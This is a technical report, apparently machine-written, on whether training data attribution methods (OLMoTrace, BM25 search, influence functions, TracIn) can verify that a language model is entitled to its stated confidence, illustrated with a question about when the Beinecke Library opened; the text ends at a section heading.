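# Can training data attribution verify when a language model is entitled to be confident?

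## What it would mean for a model to be entitled to confidence

Training data attribution methods score training examples by how much each contributed to a given output of a language model. One proposed use is to check the model's confidence. If a model gives an answer and a high probability that the answer is right, attribution might show whether anything in the training data supports that probability. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) suggest this use near the end of their position paper, *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*. They ran no experiments on it, and they concede that attribution methods are still immature.

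Suppose a user asks a model when Yale's Beinecke Library opened. The model answers "1963" and, when asked how likely that is to be correct, gives 0.9. The year is right, and a short news item, Connecticut Public's *Yale's Beinecke Library Turns 50* (2013), gives it explicitly. But what would make the 0.9 warranted?

In this report, a model is entitled to its confidence if it has supporting evidence or a reliable procedure for the answer, gives the answer because of that evidence or procedure, and is no more confident than the evidence or procedure warrants.

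### How the answer gets into the model

A language model takes in a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words, punctuation marks) and computes a probability for every token that could come next. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, describe how it learns to do this. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model predicts tokens in a vast body of text, and a loss function assigns each prediction a penalty, usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If the text reads "the Beinecke Library opened in 1963" and the year counts as one token, a model that gave "1963" a probability of 0.2 has a loss of 1.61, and one that gave it 0.9 has a loss of 0.11. An algorithm then computes the gradient, which gives the direction of parameter change that raises the loss on that example fastest and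 how steeply the loss rises, and moves the parameters a small step the opposite way.

Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant. Developers typically fine-tune the model on example responses, train it towards preferred answers, and then reward it for answers that a program can verify.

Training on the sentence about the Beinecke slightly adjusts billions of parameters rather than storing the document separately. Other sentences adjust the same parameters, and the finished model contains no record of which sentence caused which change. Attribution therefore has to reconstruct the sentence's contribution after training.

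### Two kinds of confidence

Researchers read a model's confidence in two main ways. Token probability comes from the model's own output distribution. For an answer *y* of *T* tokens to a question *x*, it is the product of the probabilities of the successive tokens, and researchers often take the *T*-th root so that long answers do not look doubtful merely for being long:

$$\left(\prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right)^{1/T}$$

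Verbalized confidence is a probability or phrase that the model generates to state how certain it is, such as the 0.9 in the Beinecke case. Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, ask the model a question and then prompt it for the probability that its answer is correct. Because the model generates "0.9" as text, just as it generates the answer "1963", the training examples that influenced each may differ.

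Verbalized confidence can be far from token probability. In the small models that *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) covers, average verbalized confidence was 25 to 60 percentage points above average token probability on the same questions, and 60 to 78 points above accuracy. Token probability also varies with the prompt. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) held each answer constant and changed only the text before it. Across five open models and four question sets, the average token score was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, this change reversed which kind of confidence looked better calibrated.

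A check on entitlement has to specify which kind of confidence it tests. Verbalized confidence is the natural choice, since it is what a user sees. It may or may not reflect an inner state of belief. Keeling and Street think it plausible that models have degrees of belief, but find the evidence inconclusive. The check can go ahead without settling that question, because it concerns the model's stated confidence and the training text behind its answer.

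### Why truth and calibration are not enough

A model that picked 1963 at random from the decade would be right, but its 0.9 confidence would still be undeserved. *Evidentialism* (Feldman and Conee, 1985) makes the same point about people. It defends the view that a belief's justification depends entirely on the believer's evidence, and notes that someone can recklessly believe an unsubstantiated claim and happen to be right. Conversely, if a misprint had spread through every article about the library, a model could have plenty of evidence for 1964 and be wrong. Attribution to training text inherits the errors in that text, however precise the method is.

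Calibration is easy to confuse with entitlement. A model is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy over many answers, so that answers given with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense stress that this is a property of a population of answers, so a model that always gives 0.7 and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, even though nobody can tell in advance which answers are right.

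Suppose a model gives a hundred answers, each with a confidence of 0.9. Eighty rest on clear documents and are all correct. The other twenty are guesses, and half of them are correct. Ninety of the hundred answers are right, so the usual measure, expected calibration error (the average gap between confidence and accuracy within bands of similar confidence), is zero, even though the guesses deserved a confidence of only 0.5. The Brier score, which averages the squared difference between each confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), does reflect this problem. It is 0.09 for this batch and would fall to 0.05, where lower is better, if the model gave 1.0 to the documented answers and 0.5 to the guesses. But both measures compare confidence only with correctness, so neither shows what grounds the model had for an answer.

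A model could be calibrated even if every answer it gave were a guess. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (Saynova, Hagström and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the author Astrid Lindgren. A model that completes "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" may have learned where she was born, or only that people with Swedish-sounding names tend to come from Sweden. If that tendency held nine times in ten, a model could answer from names alone, give 0.9 as its confidence every time, and be perfectly calibrated without having read anything about the people. Saynova and colleagues examined 1,209 facts that GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019, completed correctly, and judged that 510 of the completions probably relied on shortcuts of this kind.

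They also prompted models about invented people, whose birthplaces no training document could contain. They collected more than 8,000 predictions from GPT-2 XL that stayed among the model's top three across at least five paraphrases of the question. The counts are weak evidence about current models, but they show that a guess can be stable.

*Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* (Vardi and Sedoc, 2026) takes a different approach, using the model's behaviour to grade how far a recommendation deserves reliance. Vardi and Sedoc repeat the question, reword it, narrow its context and then widen it, and a recommendation that survives all four tests gets the highest grade. Higher grades went with greater agreement among independent human judges, and the relationship was significant for six of seven models. This may be the best anyone can do for choices with no correct answer on record, but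 it can't rule out guessing on questions of fact. A model that habitually guesses 1963 for modernist libraries could give the same answer through a good deal of rewording.

### Having evidence and answering because of it

Finding a supporting document in the training data would not solve that problem. Epistemologists distinguish having good evidence for a belief from holding the belief because of that evidence, which requires what they call the basing relation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* describes it as what makes a reason the one for which a person holds a belief, and most philosophers treat it as necessary for justification. The encyclopedia's entry *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) gives a standard kind of example. Arthur justifiedly believes some premises from which a conclusion follows, but he believes the conclusion out of wishful thinking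 and not because of the premises. His belief in the conclusion is therefore unjustified, even though he has evidence for it.

A model can be in Arthur's position. Suppose its training data includes the Connecticut Public item and the building's entry in an architectural guide, SAH Archipedia's *Beinecke Rare Book and Manuscript Library*, which begins with the dates 1960–1963. Those dates do not settle when the library opened to readers. If "1963" came from the guide and the news item had no effect, the answer does not depend on the good evidence in the training data.

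The most common analysis of basing is causal, meaning that the reason has to bring about or sustain the belief. *Epistemic basing relation* (Bondy, 2017) summarizes a dispositional variant, on which a person bases a belief on a reason if losing the reason would dispose them to revise or drop the belief. Attribution estimates something similar, because a training example's influence is the change in the model's output that would follow from removing or reweighting it. The parallel is useful, but the philosophical literature contains three warnings about it.

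Redundancy can hide a training page's influence. If forty pages give 1963 as the opening year, removing any one of them may not change the model's answer, so each page will seem to have no influence even though together they produce the answer. The philosopher Kevin McCain's account of basing includes a reverse test, which keeps the reasons in question, removes the belief's other direct causes, and checks whether the belief survives. For a model, that would mean checking whether the supporting pages are enough to produce the answer without the rest.

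Something can also cause a belief without being evidence for it. In Alvin Plantinga's example, a man sees Sylvia, is so rattled that he spills his tea, and comes to believe that his leg hurts. Seeing her helped cause the belief but is no evidence for it. Similarly, a page about the Beinecke might raise the probability of "1963" only because it is full of dates from the 1960s, not because of its sentence about the opening. An influence score measures how large the page's effect is, but not which of these explains it. Changing the year in that one sentence and estimating whether the answer would change to match might distinguish the two cases.

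Most people cannot recall how they learned that tigers are native to Asia, yet they seem justified in believing it. Some philosophers explain this by counting the original, forgotten source as the basis for the belief. Others hold that a belief cannot rest on a reason the believer no longer has. Since a model does not keep its training documents, using attribution to verify entitlement requires accepting the first view. That is a real commitment, but it seems modest because the tiger case makes the first view hard to give up.

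### Four conditions to check

Put together, these distinctions give four conditions for the 0.9 to rest on evidence in the training data.

1. Support exists. Some training text states or entails that the library opened in 1963. A search of the training data tests this.
2. The support influenced the answer. Attribution methods estimate this, for instance with influence functions, which approximate the effect of removing an example without retraining the model. Retraining experiments then test the estimates.
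3. The influential text really does state or entail the answer. Someone, or another model, has to read it and judge.
4. The confidence matches the strength of the support. This takes an account of where the stated number comes from, and then a rule for accepting or flagging the answer.

Searching for text that supports an answer and judging whether the influential text supports it give different results when one document supports the answer and another produced it, as with the news item and the architectural guide. Judging support also takes more than spotting the right year. The Connecticut Public item gives the date, but it also reports that the library opened "50 years ago this month", and a reader can work out 1963 from that phrase only by knowing that the item dates from October 2013.

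Matching confidence to support is the least well defined of the four. Feldman and Conee's rule is that the justified attitude is the one that fits the evidence. For example, nobody has evidence on whether the number of ducks in the world is even, so the fitting attitude is to suspend judgment. The rule is clear in extreme cases, but it does not give a formula for how confident a model should be when its support is one local news item, or forty pages copied from one another. A workable substitute is to collect many answers with similar support and check how often they are right, which amounts to measuring calibration within each such group. The definition of entitlement also excludes only overconfidence. A model that gave 0.6 for a well-documented date would be too cautious, but it would not be claiming more than its evidence supported.

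Low confidence can have other causes too. *Why Don't You Know?* (Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues, 2026) scored how well confidence measures rank right answers above wrong ones, with 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for chance. Verbalized confidence scored 0.61 on questions with a single answer and 0.26 on questions with several acceptable answers, the largest drop of any measure tested. A mismatch between confidence and support is easiest to interpret on questions with one answer, like the Beinecke one.

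### Reliability without stored evidence

All four conditions assume that entitlement comes from evidence. The main rival view, process reliabilism, does not assume this. Conee and Feldman, who criticize the view in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, define it as the claim that a belief is justified if and only if it results from a process that reliably leads to true beliefs. On this view, a model that multiplies two six-digit numbers correctly nearly every time is entitled to high confidence in the product, even if no document contains it. Educated guesses could also qualify. *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's `Factual' Predictions* (2022) treats guessing Rome for a person with an Italian name as sensible when the training data lacks the fact, but as a failure to use what the model learned when the data contains it.

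A standard objection to reliabilism is the case of Norman, who has a perfectly reliable power of clairvoyance but no reason to think he has it. His clairvoyance leads him to believe that the President is in New York. Many philosophers judge this belief unjustified, even though the power that produced it is reliable. A model that answers "1963" with no supporting reason, through a process with an excellent record, seems to be in much the same position. Whether that counts against the model depends on how much weight one gives to the intuition that Norman's belief is unjustified.

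The generality problem is more of a practical obstacle. The process that produces a belief belongs to many types at once, and its reliability depends on which type one picks. The process behind "1963" can be described as answering questions, answering questions about dates, or answering questions about buildings at Yale. A model might be right 60% of the time on one of these and 95% on another, and the answer doesn't show which figure the 0.9 should match.

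A model can be entitled to confidence because it has evidence for an answer or because it produced the answer by a reliable procedure. If an answer fails the four conditions, support in the training data has not been shown, but the model may still be entitled to confidence on reliabilist grounds. Those grounds need a separate test, on answers that no document states.

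## Searching the training data for text that supports an answer

The first condition, that some training text supports the answer, is the easiest to check because it requires searching the training data but not access to the model's weights. But developers often keep their training data private, so most published work uses models with public training data, such as the OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI and the RedPajama models from Together AI.

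### Suffix arrays and BM25

Rereading trillions of tokens for every query is impractical, so exact-phrase search needs an index, usually a suffix array. A suffix is everything from one word to the end of the text, so "the library opened and the library closed" has seven. In alphabetical order, they begin "and the", "closed", "library closed", "library opened", "opened", "the library closed" and "the library opened". The array stores only their starting positions, in that order: 4, 7, 6, 2, 3, 5, 1. Sorting puts all occurrences of a phrase next to each other, so the two for "the library" are the last two entries. A program finds the matching entries by repeatedly halving the list, and the number of matching entries is the number of times the phrase occurs. For 4.6 trillion tokens, this takes about 42 halvings.

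A suffix array finds only exact wording. BM25, a standard search formula, ranks documents by the words they share with a query, in any order. For a query *Q* and a document *D*, the score is

$$\sum_{w \in Q} \mathrm{IDF}(w)\,\frac{f(w,D)\,(k+1)}{f(w,D)+k\left(1-b+b\,|D|/\bar{\ell}\right)}$$

Here *f*(*w*, *D*) is the number of times the word *w* occurs in the document, |*D*| is the document's length, and ℓ̄ is the average document length. IDF is a weight that is larger for rarer words. It is roughly the logarithm of the number of documents divided by the number that contain the word. In a billion documents, a word that occurs in 10,000 of them would have a weight of about 11.5, and a word that occurs in half of them about 0.7, so "Beinecke" counts for far more than "when". The constant *k* limits how much a document's score rises when it repeats a word, and *b* limits how much it rises because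 the document is long.

BM25 still finds a sentence when its words are rearranged, but it doesn't match synonyms. It also doesn't measure whether a document answers the question. The news item on the Beinecke and the architectural guide would both rank highly, since both contain the library's name and the year. Even so, BM25 is a common baseline for influence methods.

### How OLMoTrace searches a whole training set

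*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) is a public tool that searches all of an OLMo model's training data, including its post-training data. For the largest of the three models it covered, that was 3.2 billion documents, or 4.6 trillion tokens. The tool processes a model's response in five steps.

1. It finds every stretch of the response that occurs word for word in the training data and is not part of a longer match. A span can't start or end in the middle of a word or run past the end of a sentence.
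2. It keeps the spans least likely to occur by chance. For each span it multiplies together the frequencies of the individual tokens, so long spans with rare words get the lowest products, and it keeps one span for every 20 tokens of response.
3. For each remaining span, it fetches up to ten documents that contain it. If there are more than ten, it picks ten at random.
4. It merges overlapping spans, and merges excerpts that come from the same document.
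5. It ranks the documents by BM25, with the user's question and the model's response together as the query.

In the first step, the program does one lookup for each token in the response, which avoids the slow work of trying every possible span. It searches the sorted list for the text from that token to the end of the response. That text almost never occurs in the corpus, but the search ends between two neighbouring entries, one of which shares the longest possible opening with it. On 98 conversations with an average response of 458 tokens, the first three steps took 4.46 seconds on average. They ran on one machine without graphics processors but needed 40 terabytes of fast disk.

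In one of the paper's examples, OLMo wrote that the Space Needle "was built for the 1962 World Fair", and the tool showed training documents containing those words, often with a link to the original web page. This is close to what a check on confidence needs, but Liu and colleagues warn against treating the retrieved documents as supporting evidence for the response or as its cause. Their evaluation measured only topical relevance, which GPT-4o scored from 0 to 3. The average score was 1.82 for the top document and 1.50 for the top five.

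This design works poorly for short answers. If the response is only "1963", the tool would fetch ten random documents from the huge number that contain the year, and BM25 could only reorder those ten. An auditor would have to write out a full sentence, such as "the Beinecke Library opened in 1963", and hope that some document used the same words.

Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets*, measured how well two systems find the source of a text after some of its words change. They cut fragments from computer programs, replaced some of the recurring names with random strings, and searched 100,000 programs for the originals. Their score is 100 if the true source always comes first and 50 if it always comes second. OLMoTrace scored 44.3 on fragments of 60 tokens and 67.3 on fragments of 480. Their own system, which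 compares learned numerical representations and then short overlapping pieces of text, scored 89.6 and 99.3. The comparison somewhat favors their system, because its scores seem to come from a test in which only half the fragments went through the renaming step.

The scores were low because each replaced name broke a long match into shorter ones, which many unrelated programs share. On seven-token fragments, which rarely contained a replaced name, OLMoTrace outscored the rival system 26.1 to 10.5. The test used code rather than prose, but the renaming was mild. Each eligible name had a one-in-five chance of being replaced, and a journalist who rewrites a press release changes much more than that.

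### Telling the source from a near copy

Searching by meaning gets around the wording problem, but it can return a page that is about the right subject and still lacks the answer. Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) tested for this in *DataDignity*. They had language models write 3,537 encyclopedia articles about things that do not exist, then trained nine open models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on the articles. Because the subjects were invented, a model could have learned the facts only from this material. Each article came with paraphrases, which count as valid sources, and with "anti-documents", which keep the topic, the name and much of the wording but delete or change the facts that answer the test questions. An anti-document for the Beinecke would describe the building in detail but leave out the year it opened.

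Li and colleagues then asked each model questions about the articles and ran eleven search methods on its responses. Most of these methods compare texts by learned representations of their meaning; none was BM25 or an influence method. The researchers measured how often a valid source appeared among the top ten documents. Even with the best method chosen separately for each model, the rate was 55.7% on plainly worded questions and 12.0% on questions that referred to the subject only indirectly.

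A ranker trained to separate sources from anti-documents reached 77.2% and 17.7%. It learned from responses with known sources, which an auditor of a real training set would rarely have. It could also use the model's internal activations, so it needed more than the corpus.

Even these figures may overstate how useful the methods are for verification. A method gets full credit if the true source is in the top ten, whether or not an anti-document ranks above it. A reader who checks all ten documents from a high-scoring method will therefore probably find the support, but the score doesn't show that the top document can be trusted without reading it.

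### Why the number of documents should matter

A search can also count how many documents support an answer. Every document that gives 1963 as the opening year pushes the model's parameters in a similar direction during training, so a fact stated in forty documents should be easier to learn than a fact stated in only one. The best-known theoretical result about counts is a theorem in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023), which gives a minimum rate at which a model will produce hallucinations, meaning statements that are plausible but false.

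Suppose that a training set has *n* documents, each stating one fact, and that *M* is the number of facts that occur exactly once, divided by *n*. Then with probability at least 1 − δ, the model's hallucination rate *H* satisfies

$$H \;\ge\; M - C - \frac{3e^{-s}}{\delta} - \sqrt{\frac{6\ln(6/\delta)}{n}}$$

*C* is the model's miscalibration, and *s* describes how rare truths are: there are at least *e*ˢ false statements for every true one.

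For example, suppose 200,000 of a million documents each state a fact found nowhere else, so *M* is 0.2. If *C* is 0.03, *s* is 20 and δ is 0.01, the third term is less than a millionth and the last is 0.006. At least 16.4% of the model's statements of this kind will then be false, however good the training method.

The argument rests on a statistical result, the Good–Turing estimate. If a fifth of the facts in a sample appear only once, about a fifth of the facts in the next batch of text will be new. A calibrated model gives unseen statements about as much total probability as they have in real text. But nothing in the training data separates the true unseen statements from the false ones, and vastly more of them are false, so nearly all of that probability goes to falsehoods.

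In the theorem's sense, a model is "calibrated" if the statements it generates with a given probability are, on average, that common in the text it learned from. This kind of calibration does not measure whether answers given with a stated confidence of 0.9 are right nine times in ten. Post-training can reduce hallucination by making a model less calibrated in the theorem's sense, so the theorem does not make hallucination inevitable in a finished assistant.

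The theorem also relies on strong assumptions. The training documents must be independent samples with no errors and at most one fact each, and the model must write without a prompt. Most importantly, every unseen statement must be equally likely to be true and have the same expected frequency. That might be roughly true of statements about what strangers had for lunch, but it is false for arithmetic, where a model can learn the rule. Kalai and Vempala exclude such facts, and they see no statistical reason for a model to hallucinate about facts that tend to appear many times, such as the titles of published books.

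*Innovation* (2026) points out that the bound becomes empty for large training sets without the assumption about equal expected frequency. The third term is then multiplied by *n*. In the example above, that term would rise to 0.62, which is more than *M*, so the theorem would guarantee nothing.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extended the result to models that answer prompts and can reply "I don't know". In the paper's example, if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a model that has only been pretrained should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

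The proof is about facts that are absent from the training data. It uses facts that appear there once only to estimate how many absent facts there are. The theorem therefore gives a reason to expect more errors on some kinds of question than on others, but it does not show that an answer with a single supporting document is unreliable.

In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the relationship with very simple models that predict each item from the one before. They trained these on 10,000 statements about films and varied the share of facts that appeared only once. As that share rose from 0 to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0 to about 50%. Miscalibration also rose, so the hallucination rate could stay well below *M* without violating the theorem.

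They found the same upward trend when they fine-tuned four older language models (two versions each of T5 and GPT-2) on invented biographies. Then they repeated 5% of the examples ten times late in training. In the smallest model, hallucination fell by about 40% while the share of facts seen once stayed the same. The repetition had made the model less calibrated, as expected from the theorem. In the GPT-2 models, though, late repetition increased hallucination, and only early repetition reduced it, by 8 to 10%. The direction of the main effect seems reliable, but its size clearly depends on the model, so these numbers can't be assumed to hold for current models.

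### Counts as a test of single answers

A trend across thousands of facts may be of little use for judging one answer. In *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection*, Zhang, Gotti and colleagues (2025) tried to judge individual answers using counts from the training data. They built on *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2023), which found that models answer less accurately when the people, places and things in a question are rare in the pretraining data. That method required identifying the named entities in every document. Zhang and colleagues wanted a simpler method that would also work for questions containing no named entity, such as who said "I think, therefore I am".

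They built a suffix array over the 1.3 trillion tokens that RedPajama's models were trained on and used it to count how often n-grams, or runs of *n* consecutive tokens, appeared there. For each question, they counted runs of one to five tokens, as well as key phrases that GPT-4o picked out. For each answer, they counted single tokens, pairs and the complete text. The questions came from TriviaQA and NQ-Open, where the model answers from memory, and from CoQA, where it mostly copies a phrase from a passage in the prompt. In the main results, they counted any answer that did not exactly match a reference as a hallucination, even if it was correct but worded differently.

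They first measured each signal separately by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5. Counts for the question reached about 0.6 on TriviaQA and NQ-Open and showed no relationship with correctness on CoQA. The average log-probability of the answer's tokens, the logarithm of the token-probability score defined earlier, did better than any count.

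Next they trained classifiers to separate right answers from wrong ones, on balanced sets where guessing would be right half the time. The table gives accuracy on answers held out from training, with the standard deviation over five runs. For each set, the last two columns show the best result from two decision trees and a small neural network.

| Question set | Log-probability threshold | Classifier, log-probability only | Classifier, counts added |
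|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.762 ± 0.018 | 0.776 ± 0.023 | 0.781 ± 0.018 |
| NQ-Open | 0.642 ± 0.126 | 0.588 ± 0.076 | 0.733 ± 0.066 |
| CoQA | 0.697 ± 0.012 | 0.712 ± 0.012 | 0.728 ± 0.010 |

On TriviaQA, most of the small improvement over the threshold came from using a more flexible classifier, and the counts added half a percentage point. The gain on NQ-Open looks much larger, and a deeper tree reached 0.752, but the runs varied so much that the true gain could be far smaller.

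A more awkward problem with the NQ-Open result is that the model sometimes failed to answer and just printed "Q:", the label that introduced each question in its prompt. It did this, for instance, when asked when the Tower of London was finished. These outputs all have the same count score, so a classifier can pick them out easily. One branch of a decision tree isolated 57 wrong answers, and all three examples that Zhang and colleagues print from it are of this type. Counts helped there by catching a formatting failure, which is useful but is little evidence of whether the training data supports an answer.

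The same failure helps explain why very frequent answers were often wrong. Answers that occur extremely often in the corpus tend to be stock phrases or formatting. Below a certain frequency, answers are more often real names, and among those, answers with higher counts were more likely to be right. An answer's count measures how common the string is anywhere in the corpus, and "1963" occurs in many documents that have nothing to do with Yale. Support depends on how many documents connect the year with the library's opening, which can't be established by counting words separately.

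Combined with other information, counts might still help someone decide whether to accept an answer. On this evidence, they are too weak to rely on alone, at least for the small, older models that Zhang and colleagues studied.

### What a miss and a hit show

A search that finds no match may mean only that the training data used different words. In NQ-Open's questions, 21% of four-token runs and 44% of five-token runs occur nowhere in the 1.3 trillion tokens. Many of the missing runs are ordinary, such as "asked king to send him". The index can also omit training data, as when Zhang and colleagues left out RedPajama's books for copyright reasons.

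Some correct answers, such as the results of arithmetic and new scientific predictions, may have no supporting document in the training data. In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) trained models to propose chemical formulas with given properties and changes to DNA sequences with given effects. They counted a proposal as a discovery only if it exactly matched a result from after the model's knowledge cutoff. Models made more discoveries when their training data contained more facts that appeared only once. This result fits badly with the assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. For science, Uzunoglu and colleagues instead assume that the known data makes some candidates more plausible than the rest.

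How much a failed search should count against an answer therefore depends on the question. If a model gives a stranger's birthday with 0.9 confidence, and several searches of a complete index, by wording and by meaning, find nothing, there is good reason to distrust that confidence, because a birthday can't be worked out from a name. The same result would mean very little for a sum, which the model may be able to calculate without having seen the answer.

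A hit is stronger evidence, once someone has read the document to check it, because matching words can occur in a sentence that denies the claim or on a page about another library. If the document states the answer, the training data contained evidence for 1963, which meets the first condition. But the search would have returned the same document even if the model had answered for some other reason. Finding out whether the document affected the answer requires estimating how the answer would change without it.

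## Estimating which training examples influenced an answer

The direct way to find out whether the Connecticut Public item affected the answer "1963" is to retrain the model without it and repeat the question. The difference between the two models' outputs is the item's leave-one-out effect. Measuring this effect for each of a billion documents would take a billion training runs, so attribution methods try to estimate it without retraining. Most of these methods build on the influence function, a tool from 1970s robust statistics that Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang applied to deep learning in 2017.

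### Deriving the influence function

Let *z*₁ to *z*ₙ be the training examples, θ the model's parameters, and *L*(*z*, θ) the loss on one example. The derivation assumes that training finds the parameters with the lowest average loss:

$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(z_i,\theta)$$

Let φ(θ) be the output under study. For the Beinecke answer, it could be the log-probability of "1963" after the question. For the verbalized confidence, it would be the log-probability of "0.9" after the question, the answer and the request for a probability. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven et al., 2026) derives the influence function from the leave-one-out effect in a few steps.

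They start by giving one example *z* an adjustable extra weight ε:

$$\theta^*_\varepsilon = \arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(z_i,\theta) + \varepsilon L(z,\theta)$$

Setting ε = 0 gives ordinary training, and setting ε = −1/*n* removes the example because the extra term cancels its share of the average. Varying ε between these values makes removal a smooth change, so we can analyze it with calculus.

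At a minimum, the slope is zero in every direction. For every ε, therefore,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla_\theta L(z_i,\theta^*_\varepsilon) + \varepsilon\,\nabla_\theta L(z,\theta^*_\varepsilon) = 0$$

Now increase ε slightly from zero. The optimum moves, which changes the gradient of every example, and the extra gradient of *z* enters the sum. These two changes have to cancel, or the slope would no longer be zero:

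$$H\,\frac{d\theta^*_\varepsilon}{d\varepsilon} + \nabla_\theta L(z,\theta^*) = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{d\theta^*_\varepsilon}{d\varepsilon} = -H^{-1}\nabla_\theta L(z,\theta^*)$$

*H* is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. The last step is the chain rule, which turns a shift in the parameters into a shift in the output. Setting ε to −1/*n* gives the estimated effect of removing *z*:

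$$\phi(\theta^*_{-z})-\phi(\theta^*) \;\approx\; \frac{1}{n}\,\nabla_\theta\phi(\theta^*)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(z,\theta^*)$$

The rightmost term, the training gradient ∇*L*(*z*, θ\*), points towards higher loss on *z*. Training on *z* kept the parameters from moving that way, so removing it lets them shift. The inverse Hessian determines how far they shift. The shift is small where the average loss curves steeply, because moving the parameters would sharply raise the loss on the other examples, and large where the loss is flat. A curvature of 100 multiplies the shift by 0.01, and a curvature of 0.01 multiplies it by 100. The query gradient ∇φ measures how much the shift affects the answer. A page therefore has a large influence if removing it would move the parameters in a direction that affects the answer but barely raises the loss on the rest of the data.

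Sign and scale conventions vary between papers. Koh and Liang's original formula gives the effect of adding weight to an example, which has the opposite sign from the effect of removing it, and many papers omit the factor 1/*n*.

The formula works for any differentiable φ, including a comparison between two answers. Sindlinger and colleagues subtract an example's influence on a wrong answer from its influence on the right one. If a page full of dates from the 1960s raised the scores of "1963" and "1964" equally, the difference would be zero. The sentence about the library's opening should favor "1963". The comparison may therefore help distinguish evidence from other kinds of influence.

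### A worked example

Suppose a model is a single number θ, fitted to the values 2, 4, 4, 5 and 10 with the loss ½(*x* − θ)². The best fit is their mean, 5. How much would the best fit change without the 10?

The output under study is θ itself, so the query gradient is 1. The second derivative of the loss is 1 for every value, so the Hessian is 1. The gradient of the loss on the 10 is θ − *x* = 5 − 10 = −5. The estimated change is

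$$\frac{1}{5}\times 1\times 1^{-1}\times(-5) = -1.0$$

Refitting to 2, 4, 4 and 5 gives a mean of 3.75, so the true change is −1.25.

The gap arises because the influence function accounts for losing the 10's pull on θ but keeps the curvature fixed. Each value contributes a fifth of the curvature, so removing the 10 leaves only 0.8 of it, and −1.0 divided by 0.8 is −1.25. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (Tong, Zou and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a formula that includes this correction. It divides the estimate by one minus the removed example's share of the curvature, which here gives a divisor of 1 − 1/5.

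For a mean of a million values, the correction would be about one part in a million, and practical methods usually leave it out. It may be larger for a page that is the only source of a fact, because little else in the training data may constrain the parameters that the page affected.

The gap also grows as more data is removed. The estimates for removing 2, 4, 4 and 5 separately are +0.6, +0.2, +0.2 and 0, which add up to +1.0. But removing all four leaves only the 10, so the mean rises by 5. Similarly, if forty pages all give 1963, the sum of their influence scores could understate their joint effect.

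### Adapting the formula to neural networks

The derivation assumes that the parameters have a single best setting and that training reaches it. Neither assumption holds for large networks. Many settings fit the data equally well, so the loss is flat in some directions and the Hessian has no inverse. Developers also stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, so the curvature can be negative.

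*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual remedy, which makes two changes. The first replaces the Hessian with the Gauss–Newton Hessian, which treats the network's outputs as a linear function of its parameters and keeps only the curvature of the loss with respect to those outputs. This matrix never has negative curvature. The second change, damping, adds a small constant λ to the curvature in every direction. Dividing a gradient by a curvature of 0.0001 would multiply it by 10,000, but with λ = 0.1 the factor is about 10.

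These changes make the formula usable, but they also change what it estimates. The result approximates how the trained model would respond to a small change in the weight given to one example, with a penalty for moving far from its current parameters and outputs. This is more local than estimating how the model would have turned out if it had never trained on that example. Grosse and colleagues expect the method to miss larger reorganizations during training, such as the formation of complex circuits inside the network.

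Size is the other obstacle. The Hessian of a model with eight billion parameters has 64 quintillion entries, which makes it too large to store, let alone invert. The gradient for a single training example has eight billion entries. Practical methods differ mainly in how they simplify the curvature and whether they compress the gradients.

### TracIn and gradient cosine

TracIn, a method from 2020, does without the Hessian. It starts from the fact that one step of training on *z*, with learning rate η, moves the parameters by −η times the gradient of *z*. To a first approximation, that step lowers the loss on a query *q* by η times the dot product of the two gradients. TracIn adds up these reductions over the steps *t* at which the model trained on *z*:

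$$\mathrm{TracIn}(z,q)=\sum_{t:\,z_t=z}\eta_t\,\nabla_\theta L(q,\theta_t)^\top\nabla_\theta L(z,\theta_t)$$

Here a positive score means training on the page made the answer more likely. Since nobody keeps the parameters from every step, the practical version uses a few saved checkpoints.

Gradient cosine is even simpler. Sindlinger and colleagues use gradients from the final model only and measure the angle between them. Dividing by the gradients' lengths prevents a few pages with very large gradients from ranking highly for every question.

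The Hessian was 1 in the worked example, so ignoring it would have made no difference, but in a language model it can matter a lot. Many pages share some gradient directions, perhaps because these reflect ordinary phrasing. Two pages can have similar gradients for that reason alone, even though thousands of others would keep the same parameters about where they are if one of the two were removed. Unlike a plain dot product, an inverse Hessian gives these directions less weight. TracIn also measures only each step's immediate effect, not how later training preserves or erases it.

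### TRAK and LoGra

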